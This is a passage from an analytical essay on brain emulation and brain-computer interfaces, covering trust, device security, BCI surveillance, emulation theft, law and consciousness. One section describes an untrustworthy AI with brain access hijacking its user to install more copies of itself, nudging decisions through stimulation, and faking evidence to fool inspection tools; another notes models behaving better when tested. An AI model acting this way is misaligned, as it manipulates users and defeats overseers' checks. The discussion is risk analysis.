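The best argument for the emulation is that she has a familiar kind of mind. People who have known her for thirty years can predict a good deal about her, and she uses words such as "fair" and "harm" much as they do. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* adds that training an AI searches through far more possibilities than its developers can imagine, while the human brain's reward system has already produced kind people. It has also produced tyrants, but people have long experience of telling the two apart.

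This advantage has shrunk since Bostrom wrote his book, because AI models now learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can use human moral concepts fluently. That fluency doesn't show that they care about what the concepts describe. A person whose enhancement went wrong could also remain fluent in moral concepts but stop caring about what they describe.

AI is easier to redesign than a human brain. Engineers can choose a structure that makes a model easier to inspect, record each stage of its training, and start again if they dislike the result. They can't do the same to a brain and still have the same person. Reading every synapse would help little, because nobody knows what pattern of connections makes someone honest.

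The comparison between emulations and AI models is closer on testing. Researchers would learn far more about an emulated scientist from the staged tests that Shulman described for superorganisms than any employer can learn about a job applicant. A thousand one-hour tests at human speed would cost $40 million at 2026 prices, while the same number of tests on an AI model would cost very little. Either the emulation or the AI model might realise that it was being tested and behave better than usual.

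Safety tests might also wrong the emulated person. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Deceiving, restarting and retraining a model are ordinary safety measures, but doing the equivalent to a copy of a person is much harder to justify. A decent project might therefore have to test an emulation less than it would test an AI.

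An accurate emulation of a well-chosen person, running at human speed among friends for a few weeks, would probably deserve more trust than an equally capable AI system. Each enhancement would reduce that advantage by making her less like the person she had been. By the time she was superintelligent, her thirty years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how she would act, and she would be harder to redesign than an AI. The safety argument for emulation is therefore strongest for uses that require little increase in her intelligence.

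### An emulation as a reference for human values

A more modest plan would use emulations only to give advice. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a civilisation with emulation could preserve entire human minds and ask them about future choices. This could be better than a written constitution, because people can't ask its writers what they meant a sentence to cover once those writers have died. Forethought adds that specially designed AI minds could do a similar job without emulation.

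The plan doesn't require the emulation to be enhanced or to compete with AI, so it avoids the two hardest premises. It still depends on an accurate copy and on keeping her values steady while she learns enough to answer.

Restarting her from the same saved state for each question would stop her drifting, but she would know nothing that had happened since her scan. Three months of briefing at five times human speed would cost about $17.5 million at 2026 prices. Afterwards she would be three months older, and whoever wrote the briefing would have shaped her opinions.

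Dai has suggested keeping the emulated people in a familiar, supportive virtual world, with company and protection from manipulation. An AI system's final goal would be whatever conclusions they would eventually reach. Running the emulations long enough to reach those conclusions would take too much computing, so in the meantime the AI would learn from living people. This protects the emulations from strange circumstances, but the AI would have to act on its own estimate of what they would decide, which might be poor.

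It would also be hard to decide whose minds to keep. One person can't represent humanity, however admirable they are. Running a panel of 100 at human speed would take two million GPUs, or 5% of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026, and would cost $4 million an hour. The panel's members would disagree about many things, so somebody would have to decide how to combine their answers. Giving each emulation a vote would reward anyone who made extra copies of themselves. Choosing people for their skill in moral philosophy would probably produce a panel much less religious than humanity as a whole.

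Even a fair panel would become out of date. If people in 1800 had preserved a representative group of minds, most of its members would probably have opposed giving women the vote. Later generations might have found it useful to ask them why, but would have been foolish to give them a veto.

In the next few decades, researchers can ask living people the same questions without killing anyone. Preserved minds would be more useful in a distant future in which everyone had been enhanced many times. If someone then wanted to know what an unenhanced person would have thought of the result, the preserved minds would be the only ones left to ask.

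## Hijacking, surveillance and theft of connected or copied minds

A person with an implant, or even an emulation with excellent values, could suffer or cause harm if someone else took control of the technology. An attacker who can only read a brain may learn what its owner thinks or intends. One who can also write to it may be able to change the owner's mood, desires or movements. Someone who holds a copy of the whole brain can pause, question, edit or delete that copy at will.

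### Security research on existing devices

Attacks that extract private information from brain signals already work to a limited extent. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues found that recordings from cheap EEG gaming headsets contained clues to facts the wearers had not chosen to reveal, such as which bank they used. On average, the clues reduced the uncertainty of a guess by about 15% to 40%.

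Security flaws are more serious in devices that write to the brain, because they can hurt the patient. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported in 2018 that the wireless link of one commercial brain stimulator had no encryption and did not check who was sending commands. Bad settings on a deep brain stimulator can cause pain or changes in mood and impulse control, so an attacker might be able to cause these effects deliberately. Nobody appears to have attacked a patient this way. Manufacturers know how to add encryption, though it is much easier to add before a surgeon implants the device.

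### An AI with access to its user's brain

The attacker might be the AI that the user meant to connect to. niplav argues that an untrustworthy AI with write access to the brain could hijack its user and get them to install more copies of it on more powerful computers. Limiting the AI to a few brain regions might not help enough, because the brain isn't cleanly divided into separate parts. Evolution also didn't prepare the brain for hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. People are better at resisting manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it.

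Steering a person may not require putting a plan into their head, which today's stimulation is far too crude to do. The woman who neglected everything else to keep pressing her stimulator's button had received no message. An AI that gave its user a faint pleasant feeling whenever they leaned towards its preferred option might change a lot of decisions. It would have to know which way they were leaning, so a device that both reads and writes would be more dangerous than one that only writes.

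A read-only device prevents this kind of attack if it has no circuit for stimulating the brain. If stimulation is only disabled in software, an intruder can turn it back on.

Read-only access doesn't prevent ordinary persuasion, and could make it more effective. The AI could still talk to its user through a screen, and the implant would show it how the user reacted to each message. niplav also imagines a user who inspects an AI's internal workings for signs of trouble. An AI that understood the inspection tools could arrange its workings to display misleading evidence, such as signs that it was suffering from being confined, and this would work whether or not the user had an implant.

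Speech implants rely on a language model to choose the most likely words, so a biased or compromised model could change what a paralysed person appears to say without interfering with their brain. Users who can see the text can catch these changes if they have a quick way to object.

Shulman doubts that AI alignment needs a direct link to the brain. He wouldn't give an advanced AI read-write access to human brains unless he trusted it, and he thinks an AI that was trying to help would already understand people very well from what they said. This seems right for healthy users, but someone who can't speak has a much better reason to accept the risk.

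### Whether interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that brain–computer interfaces could help a totalitarian state last forever. Dictatorships are vulnerable to people who hide their opposition until they get a chance to act, and interfaces could expose these people. The state could then use brain stimulation to punish dissenting thoughts as they occurred, or to stop people from feeling anger at it. Nuclear weapons would protect the regime from invasion. If dictatorships no longer fell while democracies still occasionally collapsed, the world would gradually run out of free countries.

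The last step is easy to put into numbers. If a free country has a chance *f* of becoming a dictatorship each year, and a dictatorship has a chance *r* of becoming free, then in the long run

share of countries that are free = r / (f + r)

If *f* is 0.5%, a democracy lasts 200 years on average. With *r* at 1%, two-thirds of countries will be free in the long run. If interfaces cut *r* to 0.1%, that share falls to 17%, and if they cut *r* to zero, it eventually falls to zero. This is only a sketch, because real countries affect each other, but it suggests that interfaces could greatly reduce the share of free countries without making any regime permanent. It also suggests that the decline would be slow. Even with *r* at zero, about 61% of today's free countries would still be free after a century.

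Rafferty estimated the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five guesses.

| Step | Cautious guess | Less cautious guess |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced interfaces become widespread | 70% | 85% |
| Some state uses them to control its population | 30% | 70% |
| Rule of this kind spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everybody | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.9% | 5.4% |

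He compared these totals with an estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan, which works out to about a 0.5% chance per century of lasting global totalitarianism from any cause. But multiplying the guesses doesn't tell us how much risk the interfaces add, because some of the worlds counted would have become totalitarian without them. The journal version, Rafferty (2021), leaves the numbers out.

Current decoders come nowhere near the interfaces that Rafferty claims would detect dissent "without fail". The good ones still need training data from a cooperative person. Tang and colleagues found that people in the scanner could defeat their story decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Kunz and colleagues' speech implant picked up silent counting but failed to decode open-ended thoughts.

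Punishing thoughts in real time would require far better accuracy, because people who are punished at random have little reason to change how they think. A device that checked for disloyalty once a minute, 16 hours a day, would make 960 checks a day. Even if it was wrong only once in 10,000 checks, a loyal citizen would get a false alarm about every ten days, and a country of 50 million would have nearly five million false alarms a day.

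A ruthless government could get around some of these obstacles by forcing people to sit through the training and treating a muddled signal as a sign of guilt. A device can also frighten people without working well. In 2008 an Indian court convicted a woman of murder based partly on an EEG test that its makers said could detect memories of a crime. India's Supreme Court ruled two years later that the police could not force such tests on anyone, but a dictatorship might have no court willing to rule that way.

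The need for surgery offers some protection, since a state that could operate on its whole population would already have most of the control that Rafferty fears. That protection may not last. *The brain-computer interface is coming, and we are so not ready* (Tullis, 2020) quotes the neuroscientist Jack Gallant, who sees no reason in physics why a non-invasive interface should be impossible. Rafferty's more plausible scenario begins with devices that people buy for themselves. Companies would keep the recordings to improve their products, and governments would demand access, as they already do with phone records.

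Phones are also the best reason to doubt that interfaces would change surveillance much. A government with good AI can already search nearly everything its citizens write, buy or say near a microphone. An interface would add only the opinions they never express. Those opinions matter because an uprising can surprise a regime when many people have been hiding the same one. Interfaces would therefore probably make dissent riskier, but ending it would require devices nobody knows how to build.

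Rafferty's proposed defences all have problems, several of which he admits. Countries could ban non-medical implants, but governments often drop such protections in a crisis. Companies could steer customers towards non-invasive devices that mainly read brain activity, but these might create demand for more powerful ones and would still expose dissent. He also suggests that cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses could free people by disabling their implants. However, a pulse could also disable hospital equipment, and other attackers could exploit any security flaw that liberators used.

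### Proving sincerity about a treaty

Shulman has suggested that American and Chinese leaders might use interfaces to show that they meant to keep an AI treaty, which would be a much better use of the same ability. Suppose a test passes 90% of honest leaders and 10% of liars. If each side began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the other's leader was lying, a pass would raise its confidence that the leader was honest to 90%.

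A test that good would be very hard to develop. Researchers can check a lie detector on volunteers who lie about playing cards, but not on a head of state whose scientists have spent years training him to beat it. Each government would also worry that the other's device was collecting secrets or tampering with its leader's brain. The two sides would probably have to build the device together, leave out anything that could stimulate the brain, and agree on a short list of questions.

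Even an honest answer would be limited evidence, because a leader might know nothing of a secret project, change his mind a year later, or lose office. Repeating the test, and extending it to the people who run the laboratories, would help with all three problems. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without the test, so it would be most useful for detecting what they can't see, such as a plan to break the treaty later. A government with such a test could also use it to check the loyalty of its own officials.

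### Stolen copies

The main danger for emulations is theft. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have no privacy, and that people could sell bootleg copies of them. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he describes a "partial death", in which someone destroys an emulation and restores it from a backup that lacks its most recent memories.

A thief who stole a copy of someone's mind could question it repeatedly, restoring it to the same state after each refusal so that it never remembered having refused. If the copy had a 1% chance of giving up a password each time, the thief would have a 95% chance of getting it within 300 attempts. The thief could also try thousands of arguments on a copy of a politician until one worked, then use it on the politician. Whether or not the copy suffered, the person copied would have lost control of their secrets and perhaps some of their judgement,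 possibly without ever learning of the theft.

A thief could also put stolen copies to work. When Caplan worried about coerced emulations, he assumed their owner would have some legal claim to them, but stolen copies could be coerced too.

An emulation's size would offer some protection against theft at first. A file of one to three petabytes would take between 9 and 28 days to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and a competent security team ought to notice the transfer. Running the emulation would take about 20,000 GPUs, drawing some 14 megawatts before cooling. Carboncopies argues that a hostile emulation would stand out because of its power use and hardware purchases, and a private thief running a stolen copy should stand out for the same reasons. A government or a large cloud company could still hide one emulation among the other work in a big data centre.

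The thief could also wait to run the copy, because the cost should fall steeply as computing gets cheaper. The victim couldn't invalidate the copy in the meantime, as they could a stolen password, because it would record their brain as it was on the day of the scan.

Encryption would protect a stored emulation as long as the thief lacked the key, which the owner could split between several organisations. But the computer has to decrypt the emulation to run it, because known ways of computing on encrypted data are far too slow for something this large. Anyone who controlled the computer while the emulation was running could copy it, so owners would have to trust their own staff.

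### Eckersley and Sandberg on security and timing

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends largely on whether computer security favours attackers or defenders. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. This makes sense because emulations need only hardware to multiply. A group that could break into other people's data centres could use them to run more copies of its best hackers, who could then break into more. A government that feared this might attack a rival's programme before it was finished.

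Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on secrecy also depends on security. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, they think publishing the technology would make it safer, because nobody would gain a large lead and there should be less temptation to steal it or strike first. If computers are hopelessly insecure, openness could be worse than secrecy, since thieves would already have the software and would need only a brain file and some hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software. People's scans would have to stay private whether or not the technology is open.

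They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, for much the same reason Sandberg gave in discussing hardware overhang. Chips have become much faster since then, so some of that advantage is gone. They suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because this would increase the initial number of emulations. A larger first group might leave less power with any one person's copies, but it would also mean running people whose faults nobody knew how to repair.

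### The law in late 2026

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the broadest set of rules, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to slides published by Inserm (2026), the negotiations included a meeting of 160 experts from 80 countries in May 2025. The member states adopted the Recommendation that November, but UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can use to write their own policies.

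A guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions sets out the main provisions of UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology. States should make sure that nobody uses neurotechnology for social control, for enforcing political conformity, or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". Employers may use it only with workers' active consent, which they can withdraw at any time. The recommendation also calls for common cybersecurity standards and protection against devices that exploit the brain's reward system. It covers data such as eye movements and heart rate when someone uses them to infer a mental state. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that people should be free to choose at any time whether to use the technology.

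The wording allows states to require either explicit consent or "a legal basis" for collecting neural data, so a dictatorship can permit collection without consent by passing a law.

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete the brain data it held on Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment.

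At least four American states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so it might not cover a headset that tracks its wearer's mood for advertisers. California's excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as the heart-rate data that UNESCO's text includes. These are mainly consumer laws, so they restrict companies much more than the police.

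| | Companies reading brain data | Governments reading brain data | Harmful stimulation | Theft or copying of emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Covered, not binding | Covered, not binding | Covered, not binding | A scan might count as neural data |
| Chile | Covered | Covered in principle | Covered in principle | No specific protection |
| American state neural-data laws | Covered, with gaps | Mostly not covered | Not covered | No specific protection |

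Since 2023, companies that want to sell a medical device that can connect to the internet in the United States have had to show the FDA how they will handle security flaws. This should help protect brain stimulators from hackers, but it does much less to stop a device that works as designed from gradually steering its user. UNESCO asks states to address nudging and systems that respond to brain activity in real time, but leaves each country to decide when help becomes manipulation.

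Emulations fall almost entirely outside these rules. The first scans would kill the person, and many privacy laws protect only the living. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that current human norms would not always be appropriate for digital minds. Kidnapping law, for example, assumes a victim with one body who is missing from somewhere. A court could punish someone for stealing a brain file, but it would have no settled basis for treating the person in the file as a captive.

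## Consciousness, identity and moral status of emulated and extended minds

Whether a stolen brain file contains a captive person depends on three questions that people often conflate: whether a running emulation is conscious, whether it is the same person as the original, and what other people owe it. Answering one need not answer the others. For example, an emulation might have vivid experiences but be a new person who only seems to remember an earlier life, or it might feel nothing but still deserve protection as the last record of someone who died. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their technical survey, and most of the arguments about these questions come from philosophers.

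### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, for example when it tastes coffee or has a headache. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) argues that consciousness depends only on a brain's functional organisation, not on what its parts are made of. A brain's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on signals from outside.

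He starts by assuming the opposite and tries to show that it leads somewhere absurd:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same functional organisation, would have no experiences.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They carry on, neuron by neuron, until only chips are left.
3. The organisation never changes, so the person's behaviour doesn't either.
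4. Experience was there at the start and is missing at the end, so it either vanished at one particular replacement or faded along the way.
5. If it vanished, swapping a single neuron could switch a person's experience on and off. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it faded, someone halfway through would watch a basketball game, describe the players' bright red shirts, and see only a dull pink. They would be thinking clearly and paying attention, yet be wrong about nearly everything they experienced.
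7. Neither is believable, so the silicon copy must be conscious after all.

In another version, surgeons install a silicon duplicate of a small part of someone's brain, with a switch between the two. If the silicon produced an experience of blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch would change how an apple looks to the person from red to blue and back, and the person would never notice.

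Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, which shows that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas the person in his example thinks normally. His argument also isn't undermined if chips can't do a neuron's job, because it covers only systems that share the brain's organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature let only neurons and similar cells form a conscious system.

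Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a more damaging objection. If the chip sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain as the neurons did, it isn't absurd that the person would fail to notice a real change in experience. Chalmers thinks a subject in the switch experiment would report no change, and that this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But the subject would report the same thing whether or not the experience had changed, so the report isn't evidence for either theory over the other.

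Chalmers still has a good argument against rejecting his view. The molecules in a living brain change all the time without affecting what its neurons do. If experience depended on these molecular details, anyone's experience could be changing from moment to moment without their noticing. He calls his case a plausibility argument rather than a proof, which seems about right.

### Searle and the simulated storm

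An emulation running on ordinary chips differs from the silicon brain in this story because each chip would do the calculations for millions of neurons instead of replacing a single one. To cover this case, Chalmers imagines a tiny person doing the job of each neuron. These workers gradually take over each other's jobs, keeping written notes of each neuron's state, until one worker does everything. He argues that if the notes preserve the organisation, the experience survives too, though the worker wouldn't be the one having it.

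The philosopher John Searle argued that following the right program is not enough to produce a mind. In his example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of it. Searle thought that real brains produce consciousness through their biology, and that a simulated brain would no more produce it than a simulated storm would make anyone wet.

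Searle also had an answer to gradual replacement, which Chalmers quotes. He imagines that as the chips go in, the patient's experience shrinks and they lose control of their behaviour. They want to cry out that they are going blind, but hear their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the brain's organisation is unchanged, so no process in it could be the wish to cry out. This answers the case of the trapped patient, but Searle could say instead that the patient's experience fades without any thought of protest. The argument then returns to whether people could fail to notice their experience fading.

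*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) responds to the argument that a simulated brain would no more be conscious than a simulated storm is wet. Simulated water doesn't wet the computer because wetness depends on the material, but a computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding two and two really does add them. The comparison with water assumes its own conclusion, because the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like addition.

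Kanai and Ma set two conditions for a simulation to have the same consciousness as a brain. The states that matter must be real physical differences inside the machine, and interfering with one of them must have the same effects as interfering with its counterpart in the brain. These conditions rule out a film of a brain, a connectome stored on a disk, and a giant lookup table with the right answer to every question. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer meets them. They also prove that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any machine with the same organisation as a brain has the same consciousness, but they admit that the proof follows almost at once from their definitions. The proof is still useful because critics must then specify what a simulation is missing, such as metabolism or electric fields, and why it matters.

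A real emulation would only approximate a brain. Kanai and Ma show that if experience changes smoothly with organisation, an error smaller than ε in the organisation changes the experience by less than Lε, where L measures how sensitive experience is to such errors. Nobody knows the value of L, and since a small change in dopamine can turn a cautious person into a gambler, it would be rash to assume that L is low.

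### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a specific reason why a computer might lack consciousness. On this theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately, and this amount is called Φ (phi). When systems overlap, only the one with the most Φ is conscious.

In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, and Christof Koch argue that a perfect simulation of a brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated giant star does not bend the space around the computer. They suspect that the hardware would break up into many tiny systems with low Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, because each circuit in a digital chip connects to only a few others.

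*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a computer built from 117 logic gates that can do everything a particular system of four gates does. By IIT's measure, the four gates form a single whole, but the computer divides into separate fragments. The fragments would have the same structure whichever system the computer was simulating.

IIT doesn't require a conscious system to be biological. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. A supporter of IIT can therefore agree with Chalmers about replacing neurons with chips, provided the chips are wired like neurons. They need only reject the step in which a single worker takes over every neuron's job.

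That doesn't answer the fading argument, because engineers could merge the chips gradually too. Somewhere between a brain of separate chips and a single fast processor, experience would have to fade or vanish while the person went on describing it as usual. Supporters of IIT accept this because they think consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does. Their view implies that a rational person's sincere description of their own experience could be entirely wrong.

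Critics also doubt that IIT rules out consciousness in computers. The theory requires a search through every way of dividing a system into parts, at every level of detail, for the one with the most Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers asked why no level of a running computer should have high Φ. Kanai and Ma add that treating transistors as the basic parts is itself a choice, and that some combination of them might better reflect how the machine works. If experience could also exist at more than one level at once, an emulation might be conscious at its own level whatever the transistors were doing, though Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that it can be.

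If integrated information theory (IIT) is right, the same brain file could be conscious on chips built like a brain but unconscious on GPUs. Someone hoping to survive through emulation should then insist on the brain-like chips, while a laboratory planning a painful test should use GPUs. The emulation would give the same answers on both, so asking it could not reveal whether the choice of hardware had made a difference.

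### Whether the emulation would be the same person

Suppose Ana agrees to a scan. The table shows whether she would survive according to three views of what survival requires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that being the same person matters less than people suppose, and that how much of someone's mental life continues is what matters.

| View | A scan that destroys her brain | Two copies running at once | An implant that slowly takes over her thinking |
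|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity: her memories, character and plans carry on in exactly one successor | She survives, if the copy is accurate | Neither copy is Ana | She survives, if each change is small |
| Bodily continuity: her living brain or body carries on | She dies | Neither copy is Ana | She survives |
| Parfit | About as good as surviving | About as good as surviving | She survives less and less |

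The emulation's own opinion can't settle the first case, because a faithful copy of someone who was enthusiastic about emulation would still be enthusiastic. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival, quotes a respondent who made this point.

Bodily continuity fits the ordinary thought that Ana died on the table, but it has trouble with gradual replacement. Bodies replace their own material all the time, so many people would say that Ana survived if surgeons swapped her neurons for chips over ten years. Doing the same in an afternoon could produce a physically identical result. Chalmers also worries about speed, so he keeps the part that his switch controls well below half the brain. Swapping half at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.

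Ana has to decide without knowing which view is right. Suppose she gives the emulation an 80% chance of working, a 50% chance of being conscious if it works, and a 50% chance of being her if it is conscious. Her chance of surviving is then 20%. If the emulation would run for 50 years, the scan offers her ten years on average. She should refuse if she can expect another 40 years of ordinary life, and accept if she has six months. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends choosing a first candidate of suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder. Such people would make better copies, but they usually have the most to lose.

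Suppose technicians start Ana's file in Oslo at noon and again in Tokyo at one o'clock. The copies can't both be Ana, since one can be asleep while the other is awake. On the psychological view, Ana survives in Oslo for an hour and then ceases to exist when the Tokyo copy starts, although nothing in Oslo has changed. That is hard to believe. Parfit's answer seems better. Each copy has everything that would have counted as Ana's survival if it had been the only one, so running both can't amount to her death.

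The copies are not necessarily interchangeable. After a week apart, each has memories and perhaps friends that the other lacks. Deleting the copy in Oslo would erase her new memories and end any new friendships, and she might take little comfort in knowing that the copy in Tokyo would survive.

### Schneider's warning about merging

The implant case matters most for people who hope to merge with AI. Ana's brain stays alive, but a device takes over her memory, then her planning, then most of her decisions. By the end, her neurons might do little more than move her muscles. The bodily continuity view of identity implies that Ana still exists, which suggests that the view is flawed.

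Parfit distinguished between direct connections, such as remembering last summer or still having the same ambition, and chains of overlapping connections. Small losses of direct connections add up, as they did for the scientist enhanced in ten steps. If the device makes Ana lose 10% of her remaining connections to her present self each year, she has only 12% of them after 20 years. She still passes the usual test of psychological continuity, because the chain from each day to the next never breaks. Ordinary ageing also weakens these connections, but more slowly.

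In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that merging with AI might end the life of the person it was meant to enhance. Enthusiasts often assume that a person is a pattern of information that a computer could continue. Schneider replies that they have not explained how much the pattern can change before the person ceases to exist. A large enough upgrade might replace the person with a more intelligent successor, who would remember choosing the upgrade and report that it had succeeded.

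Her warning applies most to a device that replaces working brain tissue, because the patient can't go back. It applies much less to an add-on implant that can be switched off, and hardly at all to a speech implant, which replaces lost muscle function rather than thinking. A reasonable precaution would be to turn off any implant that allows it regularly, and check that the person can still manage without it and still wants it back on.

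A device can also become part of a person in a way that creates duties to that person. An Australian woman with an experimental implant that warned her of seizures said it had become part of her. Surgeons removed it after the company ran out of money, though she wanted to keep it. Legally, the company was recovering equipment, but if a device holds some of a person's memory or self-control, removing it is closer to an injury. Those running a trial should therefore set aside money for long-term support before the first operation.

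### Sandberg's principle applied to a fly, a mouse and a person

Nobody has a test for consciousness that would work on an emulation, so researchers have to decide what to assume. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge, *Great suffering software!*). This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat an emulated mouse only as numbers.

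The principle requires little for today's virtual flies. When hobbyists put fly brain maps into video games in September 2026, one Reddit user worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He can't be certain that they aren't conscious, but current models leave out so much of a fly's biology that they are only weakly analogous to a real fly.

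An accurate fly emulation would be a harder case. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) suggests that such an emulation might well have some form of consciousness, and cites IIT in support. The citation is odd because Tononi and Koch's argument would rule out consciousness in an emulation running on an ordinary computer. The essay is more persuasive when it treats insect emulation as an early chance to write rules that human emulations will need.

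Treating an emulated fly like a real one would allow almost any experiment on it. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that British law requires a licence for experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), but not flies. But a laboratory could run a million emulated flies, and if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to suffer, a painful experiment on all of them would hurt a thousand on average. If the experiment didn't need pain signals, leaving them out would be an easy precaution.

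Researchers would have to treat an emulated mouse as they treat a laboratory mouse, by justifying the experiment and limiting the pain. This would be easier in some ways. For example, Sandberg has suggested virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of his talks, concludes that people can't know whether virtual animals suffer and so should be cautious.

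The principle is too crude, however, for choosing between live and emulated mice. If an emulated mouse has a 20% chance of being conscious, moving an experiment from 100 live mice to 100 emulated ones cuts the expected suffering by 80%. Treating the two alike would ignore this reason to switch. But emulated mice are easy to copy, and a laboratory that used 1,000 of them would cause twice the expected suffering of the experiment on live mice.

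The first human emulation will probably have faults. Sandberg points out that if doctors are not allowed to let a person in the same condition die, nobody should be allowed to switch off the emulation either. The project could have to care for many damaged "patients" with no realistic hope of a cure. At 2026 prices, each would cost about $350 million a year to run.

A faulty emulation might also suffer in ways that the original never did, such as constant panic caused by a badly modelled brain chemical. Anyone who assumed that its mental life matched the original's would then underestimate its suffering. The emulation might be unable to report that suffering, because the same fault could affect its speech.

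### Testing, pausing, editing and deleting

The best protection against that outcome is to fix most of the faults before anyone emulates a person. A project could require good results in mice and monkeys first. Its first human emulations could run for only seconds and stop automatically if their activity resembled severe pain or fear. According to the researchers' own logic, such activity should mean much the same in the copy as in the brain. Sandberg has also considered less dramatic harms, and MacSurfer lists a monotonous environment and endless hibernation among them. Even a successful emulation would need a body, things to do and people to talk to from the moment it woke.

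Pausing would cost far less, and a stored emulation feels nothing while people learn how to repair it. Biological patients have no such option, so Sandberg's analogy doesn't settle whether pausing is right. It seems acceptable if the project sets aside money for the storage and names someone outside the project who can order a restart. Pausing an emulation with no intention of restarting it amounts to deleting it. Sandberg also asks whether a human emulation has a right to run in real time, since someone who runs for one day a year would soon lose touch with everyone she knew.

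Editing an emulation should require at least as much consent as surgery does. Consent matters most when the edit changes what the emulation wants, because the edited version will probably approve of the change. Relieving someone's pain is very different from removing their objection to a painful job, although both might leave them equally cheerful. Saving the earlier version makes an edit reversible, but restoring it erases whatever the edited version has experienced since.

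In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder because it deprives society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience. Courts could apply this rule without a theory of consciousness, which is an advantage. But it gives little protection to a copy that has a backup. Someone could torture the copy for an hour, delete it and restore the backup, and almost nothing irreplaceable would be lost. The law would need a separate rule against cruelty, which would have to be based on the chance that emulations can suffer.

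### Consent given before copying

Hanson's lawyer and Shulman's superorganisms both rely on people agreeing in advance to what will happen to their copies. That agreement can't bind a copy permanently, but how much weight it has depends on whether the copy is the same person as the original. If she is, her earlier consent is like a patient's before an operation, and she can withdraw it when she wakes. If the copy is someone new, the original is like a parent, who can make many decisions for a child but can't sign away the child's life.

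*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* states that a being's moral status doesn't depend on how it came to exist, and that it is generally wrong to create a person whose life is expected not to be worth living. A copy made to do a job would therefore have the same moral claims as any other person.

A project should ask the copy for her consent again once she is awake, and again before anything irreversible. Her first answer means little because she will remember having just agreed, so the project should give much more weight to her answer after a day of work, with deletion due that evening. If she refuses, the project could pause her instead. Anyone planning to use thousands of short-lived copies should have to budget for storing those who change their minds.

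Conscious emulations would also need somewhere to take complaints. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, examines how exposed they would be to the people who run them, and concludes that several competing institutions would probably protect them better than one central body. Competition would help emulations who could move to a better host, but moving would require a legal right to take their files with them and a host with enough spare chips. Competition would also push hosts to cut costs. A public regulator still seems necessary to enforce the right to leave.

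### Counting copies

If a hundred copies of Ana have a headache, there are probably a hundred headaches. Kanai and Ma hold that two physical systems with the same organisation are two instances of the process, much as two similar brains are two people. Counting them as one would have the troubling implication that once one copy was in pain, hurting another in exactly the same way would do no further harm.

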